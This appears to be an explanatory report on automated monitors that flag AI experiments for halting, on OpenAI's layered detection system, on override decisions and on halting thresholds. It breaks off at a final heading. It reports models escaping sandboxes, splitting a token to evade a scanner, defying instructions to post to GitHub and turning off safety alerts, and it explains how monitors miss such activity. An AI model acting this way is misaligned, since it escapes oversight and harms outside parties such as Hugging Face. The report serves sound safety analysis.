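# Automated monitors that advise halting AI experiments, and who may overrule them

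## What a monitor can advise and what a human can overrule

Companies that build large AI models now run automated monitors over their own experiments. A monitor is a program, often built on AI models, that checks what a model under development is doing and alerts a person when the activity looks dangerous or unauthorised. Some alerts advise stopping the experiment, and someone must then decide whether to do so. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, rebuilt much of its procedure for monitoring and halting experiments after July 2026, when models it was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

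Suppose a company wants to know how well a new model can hack. Copies of the model work through practice tasks inside a sandbox, a computing environment with no open route to the internet or to the company's other systems. At two in the morning, an alert reaches the responder, the person on call who judges alerts first. One copy seems to have opened a connection to a machine outside the sandbox. The log is consistent with either a real breach or a mislabelled practice target. The director, who is in charge of the test and accountable for its progress, says that the run needs four more hours, that a decision in the morning depends on the result, and that the model is supposed to attack machines.

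In its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI explains that it runs hacking tests with certain safeguards off so that the results reflect what a model can do. A monitor on such a test will detect a lot of alarming behaviour that the test calls for. On 27 June 2026, two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's on-call staff responded to an alert from a hacking test by advising that the test did not need to stop.

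### What there is to halt

"Experiment" here means a training run, an evaluation or internal use, and each halts in a different way. A training run changes the model. In reinforcement learning, a common form of training, the model attempts tasks, a scoring program rates the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An evaluation measures what the model can do or how it behaves, without changing it. In internal use, employees give the model practical work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) separates this stage from research in sandboxes and from release to outsiders. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI now monitors all its frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, along with internal use of its coding tool, Codex.

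The mildest halt is to pause a session, which is one stretch of work that a model does for one user. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for models that work alone for hours or days. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and may let the model continue if the alarm was false, usually with no harm beyond the delay.

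Ending a job, which is one unit of research computing such as a single evaluation, goes further. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how Control Room, the stopping system that OpenAI announced in November 2026, does this. Every job has an ID. Each time the job requests output from a model, the software that generates the output checks with Control Room whether that ID still has permission. After a termination request, Control Room denies permission, and the model produces nothing more for that job. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the research process around the job may keep running without further output from the model. Refusing output also does not remove a program that a model has already left on another machine. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, warns more generally that stopping an AI agent at one point may leave its activity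 running elsewhere.

A halt can also cover a whole run or a whole class of runs. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models intended for release and a continuing hold on its largest planned training run, which SecurityWeek attributes to the Hugging Face incident and evidence that a coming model might be dangerously good at hacking. A single alert can trigger a halt of that size. In September a monitor flagged a model that had reached the internet from a supposedly isolated training run, and OpenAI then paused its frontier reinforcement learning while it strengthened containment, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. The evidence can also build up slowly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes staff tracking the monitors' flags across training steps and using the trend when deciding whether to continue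 or modify a run.

### From detection to restart

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) models human oversight as a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide, intervene, and return to monitoring. When a machine does the monitoring and a human has the final say, it helps to split the loop into six steps.

1. Detect. The monitor flags a piece of activity, such as the connection out of the sandbox.
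2. Assess. Somebody works out whether the flag is true and how bad the matter is. Software may do part of this before any person looks. NDTV Profit describes an investigating AI agent that checks the purpose of an evaluation and reconstructs the sequence of events.
3. Advise. An alert becomes a halt recommendation when its text advises stopping, or when a standing rule attaches that advice to every alert of its class. "Possible sandbox breach" contains no advice at all, yet under such a rule it means stop.
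4. Decide. A person with the decision right, which is the recognised authority to stop, continue or restart an experiment, makes the choice.
5. Stop. A person or a program carries the choice out. Control Room needs at most 35 seconds for this, but as CIOL notes, the count begins when the instruction arrives. Any time that people spend making up their minds comes on top.
6. Restart. Somebody settles whether the experiment may resume, and on what conditions. With its long-running model, OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, replayed earlier misbehaviour against a new monitor, and then gave a limited group access again.

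Good engineering at the fifth step can't fix a failure at the fourth. Perez argues that stopping is an institutional practice and that the image of a red button is misleading, and cites a case in which there was a red button. In February 2026, a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt began to tighten around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. None of them pressed the marked stop button nearby, though doing so required no permission or expertise. A transit employee finally pressed it, and the man died ten days later.

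### Three acts that people call override

An override is a human decision to continue despite a signal to stop from a monitor, an adviser or an interlock. An interlock is a device or program that prevents an operation while a dangerous condition holds. People use "override" for three rather different acts, and much of the confusion about who should have the power to override comes from not distinguishing them.

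In the hacking test, the responder may find that the mysterious machine was a practice target. Continuing then means judging the alert false, not knowingly accepting a danger. The evidence is factual (the network log, the list of permitted targets, what the model did before and after), so anyone competent to read it, including the responder, could in principle make that judgment. The responder also needs to know what the connection was for. The fact that it was allowed is a weak reason to call the alert false, because steps that each look acceptable can form a sequence that no one would approve. In one case that OpenAI reports, a scanner blocked a model because it detected an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model then split the token into two fragments, disguised them, and put them back together while its program ran, so that the scanner never received the whole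 string.

Now suppose the breach was real. The model reached another company server but seems to have taken nothing, and an engineer has closed the gap. The director still wants the result. Continuing now means accepting that the alert was true and going ahead anyway, so checking the log can no longer settle the matter. The decision depends on what could still go wrong, who would be harmed, and what four more hours of testing are worth. If other teams or outsiders could be harmed, the decision belongs with someone who answers for that harm, and being in charge of the test does not seem enough.

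Severity ratings also depend on the rater's judgement. When OpenAI replayed old misbehaviour against its new monitor, OpenAI rated everything the monitor missed as low severity. One of those items was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on that machine. The command timed out before it ran. Someone who rates incidents by what the model tried to do might have rated it higher.

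Continuing an experiment can be the right policy even when an alert is correct. OpenAI routinely does this with one class of flags in training. NDTV Profit reports that when a sample of training activity triggers a misalignment monitor, the company keeps the sample and leaves its reward unchanged, because a model that loses reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct may learn to hide the misconduct. OpenAI decided this in advance, for a known kind of flag and for a stated reason, while a director who improvises in the middle of the night has none of those advantages.

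The remaining act is to bypass a safeguard, which means switching it off or disconnecting it so that it can no longer warn anyone or stop the experiment. Suppose the monitor has fired six times since midnight and the director asks an engineer to mute it until morning. Muting doesn't show whether the current alert is true, and it silences every later alert, including any true ones. So even if the first six alerts were false, whether muting is justified depends on which protections remain and whether they would be enough on their own.

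Some bypasses have a sound purpose. OpenAI's public models have filters meant to block high-risk hacking, and a test of hacking ability would measure very little with them on. OpenAI ran its tests without the filters and relied on the sandbox, which failed in July. Because a bypass deprives the responder and everyone above them of information, someone above the director should authorize it before the run. That decision fits naturally in the safety case, a written argument, with evidence, that an activity is safe enough to carry out in stated conditions. According to Raj, OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent.

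An override here is a human decision, so a model that evades a scanner has not overridden it. Detecting such evasion is part of the monitor's purpose.

### Who has to act

How much an override matters depends on what would have happened without one. Three arrangements are in use, and OpenAI has versions of all of them.

Under the loosest arrangement, the monitor only advises. The experiment runs until a person stops it, so it continues if the responder is asleep, unsure or outranked. A false alarm takes up little more than somebody's attention. The weakness, as with the escalator, is that stopping the experiment depends on a person choosing to act when doing nothing is easier.

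A stricter arrangement has the experiment stop unless a human shows cause to continue. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that its most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and that it expects the paged teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is false. The experiment keeps running during those 30 minutes, though, and a person still has to pause it. If no one answers the page, the outcome depends on the default rule, which settles what happens when nobody decides in time. OpenAI was then still building the means to terminate evaluations automatically in that event.

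The strictest arrangement is an automatic stop, in which the system halts the experiment without waiting for anyone. NDTV Profit reports that some critical alerts at OpenAI can pause the affected work during the investigation, and the session monitor for long-running models works in much the same way. A person still decides whether to restart the work, but if the interrupted user can lift the stop with one click, it may constrain that user very little. Engineers can also make the stopping system fail-closed, so that a failure of the safeguard itself stops the activity. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes such a design, which cuts off model output if Control Room goes down.

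Automatic stops can also cause harm. Perez observes that pressing an escalator's stop button without cause can injure the people riding. Pausing an evaluation for an hour will rarely hurt anybody, so evaluations are a good place for automatic stops. The case for them is less clear when a model is used internally, because a model that halts halfway through changing a live system may leave that system broken.

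### Knowledge and interest in the same person

The case for letting humans overrule monitors is strong. Monitors are often wrong, and some of their errors are by design. NDTV Profit describes a first screening layer at OpenAI that accepts false alarms so that it misses less. OpenAI calls the first version of its safeguards for long-running models deliberately conservative and says it has been tuning them since to cut unnecessary interruptions. CIOL notes that the company has given no figures, so it is unknown how many false alerts have led OpenAI to stop a job. People on the project also know things that may not be in any log, such as what the test is for, which targets are allowed, and who mislabelled a machine last week. And if every false alarm loses a night's work, staff will start looking for ways to silence the monitor.

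But the person with this knowledge often has the most to lose from a halt. Gaube and colleagues treat "user" and "overseer" as roles that one person may hold together. OpenAI's session monitor gives both roles to one person, since the user whose work has stopped decides whether the alarm was false. Gaube and colleagues say that the economic and reputational losses from stepping in help determine whether an intervention is feasible, and that the perceived harm from errors and interventions influences how overseers interpret warning signs. The second effect is probably more serious, because a director who needs a result by morning may find the log more innocent-looking and run a risk without deciding to. The harm from a wrong decision can also fall on an outsider, as it did in July on Hugging Face, which had no part in running the tests.

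Giving the decision to someone with no stake in the result does not fully solve this, because that person may not understand the experiment. Gaube and colleagues say an overseer needs authority, expertise and a correct understanding of the situation, and they warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. A responder who may recommend a halt but cannot order one is in that position.

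Under the 30-minute rule, the people OpenAI pages include the research teams, so people with an interest in the experiment help judge the alert. The only ground for continuing mentioned in the rule is that the flag is false. A director who thinks the alert is true but harmless cannot argue that under the rule, and so has an incentive to call it false. The log would then record a mistake by the monitor, when in fact somebody had accepted a risk.

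## How monitors turn a model's activity into an alert

In the hacking test, the responder received a message about one connection, which software had picked out of everything that every copy of the model wrote and did that night. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026, describes how the company now does this. Four layers of automated checks, each more expensive than the one before, narrow down the activity, and what remains can trigger an alert to a human. "Misalignment" here means model behaviour that departs from what the company wants, such as deceiving people, acting without authorisation or manipulating an evaluation.

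OpenAI uses layers of monitoring because there is far too much activity to review in full. When Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, investigated a set of cybersecurity incidents, it had 481 million transcripts, too many for any staff to read, according to Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). A second AI model could read them, but Goodfire calls this slow and prohibitively expensive (Goodfire sells tools for looking inside models, so it has an interest in promoting that alternative). OpenAI uses very little computing on most activity and a lot on the small part that looks suspicious.

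### Probes on the model's internal activity

The first layer of monitoring examines the model's internal activity rather than the text it writes. For each token (a word or piece of a word) it processes, the model computes long lists of numbers called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers and returns a score for how closely they match a pattern associated with a known kind of problem.

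The core of a probe can be simple. Goodfire's researchers were looking for reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. Using simple made-up examples of code, they took the average activations for cheating and subtracted the average for honest work. This gave them a direction, *d*, in the space of possible activations. A probe can then score new activations *h* by the dot product *h* · *d* and flag them if the score passes a threshold. To check that the direction was meaningful, the researchers looked for the internet texts that scored highest on it, one of which was about manufacturers designing computers to be fast only during speed tests.

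OpenAI's own probes may be more elaborate, but they also add little computation, because they score activations the model has already produced. In August the probes ran on every token that a monitored model generated, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

Frontier reinforcement learning runs, which train the most capable models, and all internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to the second layer. NDTV Profit attributes this to the sensitivity of the probes, which could mean that they flag too much of this activity to be worth running, or that OpenAI doesn't want to depend on them there.

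For all other work, OpenAI's second layer checks only the activity that the probes flag and a random 5% of the rest. Developers build probes from examples of known kinds of misconduct, and OpenAI is still assessing whether its probes detect unfamiliar kinds, as the Spanish-language news site Diario TI reports. Without the random sample, misconduct that the probes can't detect would never get a more careful check, and OpenAI would struggle to find out that the probes were missing it.

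The sample is much more likely to reveal a kind of breach that the probes repeatedly miss than to catch any particular incident. If the probes miss one breach, the chance that the sample includes it is 5%. If they miss the same kind of breach 45 times, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁵, or about 90%. The second layer still has to recognise it. Sampling also gives the second layer more to read. If the probes flagged 10% of activity (an invented figure), the second layer would have to read that 10% plus 5% of the remaining 90%, or 14.5% in all.

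### From a flag to a page

At the second layer, an AI model reviews the agent's recent conversation, tool use and chain of thought (the step-by-step reasoning a model writes out as it works). The reviewer has the same context the agent had when it acted. It checks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations, then either lets the activity pass or sends it on. On frontier training runs and Codex traffic, it checks at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room in its context window (the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once). One turn can involve a lot of work, and OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart for this traffic.

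The third layer is an AI agent that investigates what the reviewer flagged. The reviewer works from recent material, while the investigator can read the monitored agent's whole history and write and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. OpenAI uses separate investigators for security and alignment. A security investigator looks for incidents that may need intervention, such as a sandbox escape. An alignment investigator looks for behaviour that deserves study even if nobody is in immediate danger, so a correct flag can lead to research without anyone being asked to stop anything.

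The last automated layer compares the transcript with network logs, other machine records and information from past incidents. The transcript contains what the agent wrote and the commands it issued, but to settle whether the mysterious machine was a practice target, the responder would want the network log, which records which machines exchanged data. OpenAI applies this layer to work it considers sensitive, including reinforcement learning, evaluations and internal Codex use. The security investigator then decides whether to alert a human. For work that skips the comparison, the investigator at the third layer can alert responders directly.

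This system checks the network logs only after an earlier layer has found something suspicious, so they are used to confirm or dismiss a suspicion, not to raise one. Frontier training runs have no probes, so an alert there depends on the reviewing model flagging something first.

When paging is on, a high-priority security alert typically reaches OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes of the initial alert. Whether paging is on depends on the work. NDTV Profit and Diario TI between them describe the arrangement below.

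| Work | First automated check | When an alert can page staff |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier reinforcement learning | Reviewing model | At any hour |
| Evaluations | Probes | Working hours |
| Internal Codex use | Reviewing model | Not at all (paging is off) |

OpenAI says there are too many false alarms to keep round-the-clock paging on for everything. That is understandable, but the July break-in began in evaluations, as does the example in this report. Under the October arrangement, an alert from a hacking test at 2 a.m. would not wake the responder.

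OpenAI also runs a version of the system on some outside use of its most capable models. The system can pause the conversation, where the product supports this, and show the user what it found. Business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. OpenAI's staff do not routinely receive these flagged cases.

### Judging a whole sequence of actions

OpenAI developed the monitor for long-running sessions, which it described in July, in response to trouble with one model, which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI tried the model on a public benchmark that involves training a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's own instructions were to post to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Earlier models in the same position had given up, but this one spent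 an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted to GitHub.

Posting code to GitHub is a very ordinary action for a programming agent. It was wrong here because of an instruction the model had received earlier, which a check of the action alone would miss.

Actions that look harmless individually can also add up to something worrying, as they did when the model split the authentication token. In another session, the model noticed that a computing resource it expected to find was missing. It explored other machines under its owner's name, then tried and failed to log in to machines that belonged to other employees. Logging in to a machine is routine, and looking for a missing resource is sensible. The search was worrying because it kept widening without a good reason, which isn't visible in any single login.

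OpenAI's session monitor judges the whole sequence of a model's actions, whereas most older controls check whether an action is on the permitted list. The monitor assesses what outcome the actions are working toward, and looks for signs that the model is getting around a limit set by the user or a safety boundary. This is harder because it involves guessing at a purpose, and wrong guesses will sometimes interrupt innocent work. That may be part of why OpenAI lets the user resume a session after a false alarm.

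The layered system's second stage is worse at tracking long sequences than its third. The reviewing model shares the agent's context, so if an early instruction has dropped out of a summary, the reviewer may lack it too. The investigating agent can recover the instruction from the full history, but only after the reviewer has flagged something. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and it trained the new model to remember them better.

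When OpenAI ran the model again in a small set of the settings where it had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, though OpenAI gave no count. The new safeguards still missed some, including the attempt to reach colleagues' machines. OpenAI notes that the model did not necessarily repeat its earlier misconduct, partly because of randomness and partly because the company couldn't rebuild the settings perfectly. So the test is evidence that the new safeguards are better than the old ones, but it can't be used to estimate how often they work.

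In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the company's decision to take the model down. He wrote that learning from failures in this way can work if each failure leads the developer to the underlying problem, but that a developer who patches one symptom after another is "sitting on a time bomb". OpenAI trained the model to remember instructions, which addresses a cause, and also used a monitor that recognises past misconduct, which is closer to a patch.

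### How much of the work the monitors cover

Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and on frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor all the training and other model use that involved tools. Diario TI reports that the misalignment monitors were not active on the hacking evaluations in which the July incident began, so better monitors would not have helped there.

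In August, OpenAI widened the requirement to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It added all tool use by Astra, a newer model, after concluding that Astra might be critically dangerous at hacking. By late October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the monitors covered every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra, all internal Codex traffic, and most work by models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI has not said what percentage of that work the monitors cover.

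Monitors can also miss activity that they are meant to cover. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week outside check by one employee of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and one of Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. The two reviewers could read OpenAI's code and the monitors' instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen of its staff. One of their main aims was to estimate how much of the agents' activity the monitors examined. According to Diario TI, they found that about 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. The figure applies to the system as it stood on 21 July, not to the October version, but it suggests that a developer can be wrong about its own coverage for months.

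In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring on this scale takes roughly 20% as much computing as the inference (running a model to produce output) being monitored, with large differences between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that the company did not say what share of its total computing it monitors, so outsiders can't work out the total overhead. If the monitors covered half of all inference, they would add 10% to the total, and if they covered a tenth, they would add 2%. A spokesperson said that OpenAI would not pass the cost on to customers. Monitoring presumably competes with research for computing, which gives people who run experiments one more reason to want less of it.

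Other developers also rely on such systems. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes AI monitors, often run on the developers' own models, as the main oversight of the agents that developers use internally. Anthropic's work on its 481 million transcripts was an investigation of incidents, while OpenAI's layered system is meant to alert a responder in time to intervene. Investigators working after the fact can take weeks and look for a pattern they already know about, but a live monitor has only minutes and often has no known pattern to look for.

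### The replay of the July incident

As evidence for the new system, OpenAI ran its current monitors over the recorded behaviour of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems in the real incident. OpenAI said it believed the warning would have given responders "time to interrupt the activity" well before the models reached external services.

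The result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI ran the replay itself, and nobody outside the company has published a check of it. OpenAI had also expanded the monitoring after the incident, partly because of it, so the replay tested the system on a case its designers had already studied. Although a failure would have revealed a serious problem with the monitor, a pass is only weak evidence that it would catch the next incident, which will probably look different.

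The replay also changed two things at once. No misalignment monitor covered those evaluations in July, whereas the replay used a much improved one. Some of the 30-hour lead may come from the improvements, and some from having any monitor at all. Running the old monitor over the same record would help separate the two effects. If the old monitor also raised an alarm within the hour, the main lesson of July would be to monitor more evaluations, which is easier than building a better monitor.

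A replay of recorded behaviour cannot test how people would have responded to the alert. The claim that responders could have stopped the agents assumes that somebody received the alert, believed it and acted. Thirty hours is ample time on a weekday, but if alerts from evaluations reach staff only in working hours, one sent on a Friday evening could wait longer than that.

The September escape from a training run is better evidence in one respect, since the monitors caught it live and their designers had no chance to prepare for it. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. But it is only one case, and an escape that the monitors missed might not appear in any account.

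OpenAI also tests its monitors on simulated attacks and artificial transcripts. Diario TI reports that monitors running on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than monitors running on two sibling models, Terra and Luna, but OpenAI concedes that it had tuned the monitor's instructions for Sol, and it did not publish the detection rates. A model that recognises a staged test may also behave differently in it, a general weakness that OpenAI discusses in its work on measuring alignment. In one study, models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising, since one might expect models to behave better when tested. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were informative, but a monitor's score on staged misconduct may not predict how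 well it detects real misconduct.

### What a quiet monitor shows

A director may well point out that the monitor has raised no alerts all night. How strongly this suggests that nothing went wrong depends on how likely the monitor was to detect a problem. Suppose that one run in 1,000 involves a serious breach and that the monitor catches 90% of breaches. After a night without alerts, the chance of a breach falls to about one in 10,000. If the same monitor covers only half of the activity, it catches 45% of breaches, and a night without alerts lowers the chance only to about one in 1,800. These figures are invented, and outsiders can't calculate the real ones for OpenAI's system because its detection rates are unpublished.

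Monika_j and Hobbhahn list claims that an independent evaluator, working inside the company, should test. Three of them bear directly on how to interpret a lack of alerts: that monitors cover all internal use, that they would detect an agent operating outside the company's control, and that the monitors themselves deserve trust. Trust is in question when a monitor runs on the developer's own models, because a monitor closely related to the model it watches may share some of its blind spots, and both may miss the same problem. Monika_j and Hobbhahn have announced a first pilot with OpenAI as a step towards such evaluations.

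An absence of alerts can also mean that the alerts were off. In October OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened and turned off alerts in an internal monitoring system during two coding tasks, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026). OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation yet and was assessing whether its models have a wider tendency to avoid monitoring. A responder can therefore conclude little from an absence of alerts without separate confirmation that the monitor was running. The same caution applies to OpenAI's statement in July that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access to its long-running model, because OpenAI was presumably relying in part on the monitor to detect it.

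The hardest problem is that an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out, may not reflect what it is doing. Much of what a reviewing model can learn about the agent's purpose comes from that reasoning. According to Diario TI, OpenAI says that its advanced models, including Astra, have gained more control over what their chain of thought reveals. *Safety Systems*, OpenAI's index of its safety work, also mentions "the remaining challenges of monitoring model reasoning" in connection with Astra. Reasoning that looks harmless is weaker evidence of innocence when the model has more control over what it writes, though this doesn't prove that any model is hiding anything.

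The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. It says that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful techniques could degrade as AI develops. An unchanged monitor that worked well on last year's model may therefore need fresh testing on this year's.

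Probes could make up for part of the loss, since they don't depend on what a model writes. Goodfire reports that its probes caught reward hacking that chain-of-thought monitors had missed. It tested three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, and found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of their attempts at three common benchmarks. It is unknown whether the same holds for OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't run probes on its frontier training runs or internal Codex traffic.

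## How often an alert is right, and when stopping is worth it

Most of a good monitor's alerts can be false, because dangerous activity is rare. Suppose a company's models run 100,000 sessions, 10 of which are dangerous, and the monitor catches 90% of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. That gives 9 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so about 8% of the alerts are real.

Bayes' rule gives the answer for any set of figures. Let *b* be the share of sessions that are dangerous, *s* the share of those that the monitor catches, and *f* the share of harmless sessions that it flags. The chance *p* that an alert is real is then

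*p* = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

If the monitor caught every dangerous session, *p* would rise only from 8% to 9%. Halving the false alarms would raise it to 15%. If 100 of the sessions were dangerous instead of 10, 47% of the same monitor's alerts would be right. So a figure for how often a monitor's alerts are right means little unless we know what kind of activity it was monitoring. A hacking test probably has more real escapes than office work, but it also has more harmless activity that looks like an escape, so the figure for a hacking test could be higher or lower.

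The 8% is an average over all alerts, and the responder usually knows more about the particular alert. The odds of a real breach start at 9 to 100. Suppose the network log shows a connection to a machine not on the list of permitted targets, and that this is ten times as likely in a real breach as in a false alarm. The odds become 90 to 100, or a 47% chance.

Anthropic has published error rates for a related system, the "auto mode" of its programming agent, Claude Code. In this mode, a classifier checks risky commands before they run and blocks those it judges dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that a quick first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of real commands and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones. Adding a second stage, which reasons at more length about the commands flagged by the first, cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. If one command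 in 1,000 were dangerous (an invented rate), about 1% of the first stage's flags would be correct, compared with about 17% of the flags that remained after the second.

The miss rates come from only 52 dangerous actions, so they are rough. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. A responder can make the same mistake when a director says the model is supposed to attack machines.

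### A rule for halting

An alert that is probably false can still justify a halt. Let *H* be the harm if the danger is real and nobody stops the experiment, *r* the share of that harm that a halt would prevent, and *c* the cost of halting. Continuing has an expected cost of *pH*. Halting costs *c* for certain, plus the harm that it comes too late to prevent, *p*(1 − *r*)*H*. Halting is therefore the cheaper choice when

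*p* × *r* × *H* > *c*

Suppose a halt costs $200,000, the harm would be $50 million, and a halt would prevent 80% of it. The threshold for *p* is $200,000 / $40 million, or 0.5%. The alert in the example has about an 8% chance of being real, so the company should halt. If it halted for all 109 alerts, it would spend about $22 million and prevent $360 million of harm.

With a threshold this low, a responder who is 99% sure that the alert is false should still stop the experiment. Given figures like these, OpenAI's 30-minute rule makes sense for its most severe alerts, but much less for alerts about minor problems.

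Halts vary widely in how much they disrupt work. When auto mode blocks a command, Claude usually finds another way to do the task, so a false alarm means one retry. The system stops the model and turns to a human only after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session. With so little disruption, it is reasonable to block on weak suspicion. At the other extreme, The Tribune reports that OpenAI's pause in training its most advanced models this autumn lasted 11 days.

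The share of harm that a halt prevents, *r*, depends mostly on how soon the halt comes. With the 30-hour lead in OpenAI's replay of the July incident, a halt in the first few hours might have prevented nearly all the harm to Hugging Face, while a halt two days later would have come after the breach. Every hour spent debating whether an alert is real lowers *r* and weakens the case for halting.

### When the director pays for the delay

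Now suppose that the director bears the whole cost of the delay, because a missed deadline counts against him, but only 5% of the harm, because the rest falls on other teams, the company's owners and outsiders. His share of the harm is $2.5 million, of which a halt would prevent $2 million. His threshold is therefore $200,000 / $2 million, or 10%. The alert has only an 8% chance of being real, so he continues.

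He has the same evidence as the company, and his arithmetic is correct. Telling him to take safety more seriously might not change his answer, but making him bear slightly more of the harm would, because he would halt if his share were just over 6%. Incentives can also distort the decision in the opposite direction. A safety officer whom the company blames for every incident but never for a delay has a personal *c* of zero, and would halt on any alert that had any chance of being real.

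### What the formula leaves out

The formula puts delays and disasters on the same scale, but some harm can't be undone. Nobody can recall stolen data once it has spread, whereas a company can usually restart a halted experiment the next day. This is a reason to prefer halting even when the expected losses are about equal, since the company can still decide to continue later.

All four quantities are also guesses, so it helps to ask how wrong one would have to be to change the decision. At a *p* of 8%, the company should halt if the harm would exceed about $3 million, so it could have overestimated the harm sixteenfold and still be right to stop. Estimates of harm based on a typical incident will probably be too low, because a few very bad incidents can account for most of the average harm.

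The formula also treats halting and continuing as the only options, but a short pause can show which is right. Suppose that pausing for an hour costs $10,000 and is enough to settle whether the alert is true. The director always pays the $10,000, but he pays the full $200,000 only in the 8% of cases where the alert is real, so his average cost is about $26,500. The harm he expects to avoid, counting only his own share, is about $165,000. He should therefore agree to pause the experiment for an hour, even though he would refuse to halt it for the night. A quick, cheap check removes much of the conflict between his interest and the company's, provided it does settle whether the alert is true.

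Finally, the formula treats each alert separately, but people remember the previous ones. After a hundred unnecessary halts, staff may learn to ignore the next alert, even if halting was the right choice each time according to the formula.

### How doctors respond to drug warnings

Hospitals have a lot of data on how people treat warnings that are often wrong. When a doctor orders a drug by computer, the system may warn of an allergy, an excessive dose, or a bad interaction with another drug. The doctor can usually dismiss the warning and continue. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of such systems. Doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of the alerts, depending on the study. Reviewers who later checked patients' records judged between 29% and 100% of those overrides appropriate.

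| Type of warning | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |
| Risk to older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

The ranges are very wide, partly because each study set its own criteria for an appropriate override. An override could be appropriate even when the warning was correct. One of the most common reasons doctors gave was that they would monitor the patient, meaning they accepted that the risk was real and planned to manage it.

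Doctors who dismiss most alerts aren't necessarily careless. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* examined 382 drug alerts and found that only 28 (7.3%) were clinically relevant, close to the 8% in the invented example. The researchers chose 20 drugs whose warnings doctors often overrode, so the share among all alerts was probably higher. A doctor could dismiss 92% of alerts like these without making a mistake, as long as the relevant ones weren't among them.

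*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covered 24,849 warnings about drug interactions in primary care practices that had already screened out many of the unimportant ones. Doctors accepted 40% of the warnings. The researchers sampled 496 overrides and judged 68% appropriate, leaving 158 that were not. Some of these put patients at risk of sharp falls in blood pressure, heart damage, or serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction to too much serotonin. The sample came from the 62 providers who overrode most often, so it may overstate the problem among doctors generally. In Poly and colleagues' review, all five studies that examined harm to patients linked inappropriate overrides to more of it.

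The usual explanation for overridden alerts is alarm fatigue, in which people who receive many false or trivial warnings stop paying attention to any of them. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* describes two Saudi hospitals where fatigue could easily have developed. The system produced 4.4 million alerts, including more than three for every drug ordered for an inpatient. Staff overrode 95% of the alerts, and for 38% of the alerts nobody recorded a reason.

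These hospital studies can't show how much of the dismissal was due to fatigue, because users who read every alert carefully would still dismiss many of them if many were worthless. To distinguish fatigue from justified dismissal, researchers need to plant a warning they know to be real and see how people respond.

### People supervising AI agents

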